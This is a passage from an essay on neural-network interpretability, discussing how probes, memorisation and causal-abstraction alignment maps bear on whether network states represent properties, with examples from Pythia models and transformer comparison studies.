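The data-processing inequality would then apply again, even though the decoders are limited, so the vectors that enter the network would always have at least as much usable information about a property as any later layer. In the XOR example, the two-bit state would already have 1 bit before the network added the product $ab$, so the measure would no longer detect that computation. By the same reasoning, as Baker and colleagues point out, one could say that the retina represents objects for the person whose brain goes on to recognise them.

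Harding suggests treating only the next layer as the downstream system, partly because the effects of changing an early state can be hard to interpret by the time they reach the output. This keeps the decoder class about the same size at every depth. But a transformer's components add their results to the state instead of replacing it, so a result can pass through several layers before any component uses it. A later layer may therefore use a property that the next layer does not.

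### Several readers and memorised answers

Many components of a transformer can also read the same state. Each attention head in the next layer reads it through its own matrices, and later layers can read whatever remains of it. If one component is linear and another has a hidden layer, only the second can extract XOR from the two-bit state, so "the state represents XOR" is incomplete unless we specify which component reads the state.

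Different downstream readers may also use the same information for different purposes. Baker and colleagues mention cells in the visual cortex that respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. Such a cell could represent an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects, or a detail of a surface's texture. If one brain area uses the signal to separate objects and another uses it to identify materials, the signal would have a different content for each. Using the reader to fix the decoder class therefore still requires a choice, but between parts of the network rather than kinds of probe. This is an improvement, because experiments can show which parts respond to a state.

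Memorisation causes a different problem. Harding interprets control tasks as a way to narrow the set of proxies, assuming that the downstream system could not be decoding a property by memorisation. Taken strictly, a rule against memorisation would exclude even the linear probe on ELMo's first layer, which learned the random tags of 71 per cent of words. The assumption may also be false. A network might recognise a common word and recall a stored fact about it, such as that "the" is an article. The rule would exclude a probe that did the same, even though that probe would be an accurate proxy.

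Yetman treats memorisation as the main rival to representation. If a network worked entirely from a look-up table of inputs and outputs, it would not need internal states that stood for features. Yetman argues that language models are not like this, citing an experiment in which Patel and Pavlick gave a GPT model sixty examples of colour codes with their names, all from one part of the spectrum, and tested it on another part. The right name was among the model's top three answers 34 per cent of the time. When they reassigned the colours systematically, keeping the relations between them, the figure was 36 per cent. When they shuffled the colours at random, it was 13 per cent. The model must have used the relations between colours, because it was unlikely to have seen the reassigned pairs before.

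This shows that the model did not rely only on a table of colours. Networks may still memorise in other cases, and a single network could handle common words from memory and rare ones by rule. Whether to admit probes that memorise therefore depends on the network and the property.

### The non-linear representation dilemma

Tests of use also need a limit on which functions count, so dropping proxies and looking only at the effects of interventions does not avoid these problems. If every function counted as a proxy in Harding's test, then for any new state an intervention produced, some proxy would be right about all the network's normal states and completely confident about the new one. That proxy's entropy would not rise, so no intervention would count as removing the property. With linear proxies alone, the test fails differently for XOR. No linear proxy succeeds, so any change to the state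 trivially meets the condition on "every successful proxy".

The result of Sutter and colleagues from the first section, that any network can be matched to any algorithm, is a more serious version of this problem. In *causal abstraction*, the method they studied, the researcher first chooses an invertible function $\varphi$, the *alignment map*, which rewrites a state as a new list of coordinates. Some of these coordinates, $\varphi(r)_Z$, are supposed to hold a variable $Z$ of the algorithm. The researcher then runs the network on two inputs, with states $r$ and $r'$, and builds a mixed state:

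$$\tilde r = \varphi^{-1}\big(\varphi(r')_Z,\ \varphi(r)_{\text{rest}}\big)$$

The swap succeeds if the network, continuing from $\tilde r$, gives the answer the algorithm would give with $Z$ taken from the second input. The share of successful swaps is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

For any algorithm that performs the task, some invertible $\varphi$ makes every swap succeed, given five assumptions:

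- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Different inputs produce different states at every layer.
- At every layer, some state leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough room to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The reason is roughly that each state identifies its input, so $\varphi$ can compute the value of $Z$ and write it into the chosen coordinates, whether or not the network ever computed it. After the swap, $\varphi^{-1}$ has to turn the mixed coordinates back into a state, and it can return one that leads to the required answer, because such a state always exists. The alignment map therefore does the computing, and the network only has to carry out the last step, from that state to the answer.

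Sutter and colleagues call the result a dilemma because researchers who use only linear maps may miss variables that the network stores non-linearly, but with unlimited maps they can find any variable anywhere. A causal test avoids the false positives of a probe only if something else limits the map, so researchers still have to decide which maps to allow, much as they have to choose a decoder class for a probe.

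Sutter and colleagues found their perfect match in random networks on the task of completing sentences like "Ann and Ben went to the bar, and Ben gave a drink to" with the right name. The proposed algorithm's only variable recorded whether the giver was the first or the second person named. They tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters, and the match in random networks was perfect at every size. The two smallest models did not learn the task in training, but non-linear maps still aligned them with the algorithm, though less accurately. The theorem does not cover these cases, because it assumes that the network performs the task.

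Trained maps do not always succeed. In a second task, a small network determined whether the vectors matched in both of two pairs or in neither, rather than in just one. Non-linear maps aligned the network almost perfectly with two algorithms that compare the vectors in a pair, and their accuracy exceeded 80 per cent even before the network was trained. For a third algorithm, which copies the first vector, accuracy stayed near 50 per cent with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their maps.

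### Replies to the dilemma

One reply is that a map built to fit particular inputs should fail on others. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names in the name task and tested it on different names, its accuracy was low. They suggest that generalisation should play a larger part in such tests. Testing on new inputs rules out the most artificial maps, but it does not fully solve the problem, because their maps did generalise to new sentences with familiar names, even in random networks. The researcher therefore has to decide how different the new inputs should be.

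Requiring linear maps blocks the theorem but does not exclude every spurious match. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear maps can combine causally unrelated features to imitate the variable a researcher is looking for, and that more flexible maps made this easier. In a verb agreement task, the subject's gender could appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. A network with such a spurious feature may also have a real one, possibly stored non-linearly. The paper still recommends more flexible maps when simple ones fail.

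Another difficulty is that an exact match between a network and an algorithm doesn't show where the network keeps each variable. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that such a match survives any invertible recoding of the network's variables. A test meant to ignore irrelevant recodings should have this property, but the match then shows only that the network and the algorithm respond alike to corresponding interventions. To locate a variable, researchers have to divide the network's coordinates into blocks, so the choice of coordinates matters again.

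The best defence of a linear limit would be that it gives the right answers where the algorithm is already known. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) provides some evidence of this kind. Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and made a hundred transformers for each. Four of the algorithms sort the list, and two count duplicates. They then compared networks by how well linear maps could turn one network's states into another's. Their score is near 1 when this comparison cannot distinguish the two networks' algorithms and near 0 when it easily can. The score was high for networks with the same algorithm, and averaged 0.43 among the four sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. Linear similarity therefore followed the algorithms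 closely, although all hundred versions of each came from one hand-written network and may have had more than the algorithm in common.

Sutter and colleagues' results also favour simple maps, at least as a comparison. For the largest Pythia model, an eight-layer map matched the algorithm almost perfectly throughout training and even before it began. Maps with one or two layers did so only later, and linear maps came close only once training was complete. The linear maps' scores rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy on the task, so the linear result seems to be the one that reflects what the model learned. Sutter and colleagues share that intuition but say they cannot justify it formally. Their linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model, so even these maps may have learned part of the task.
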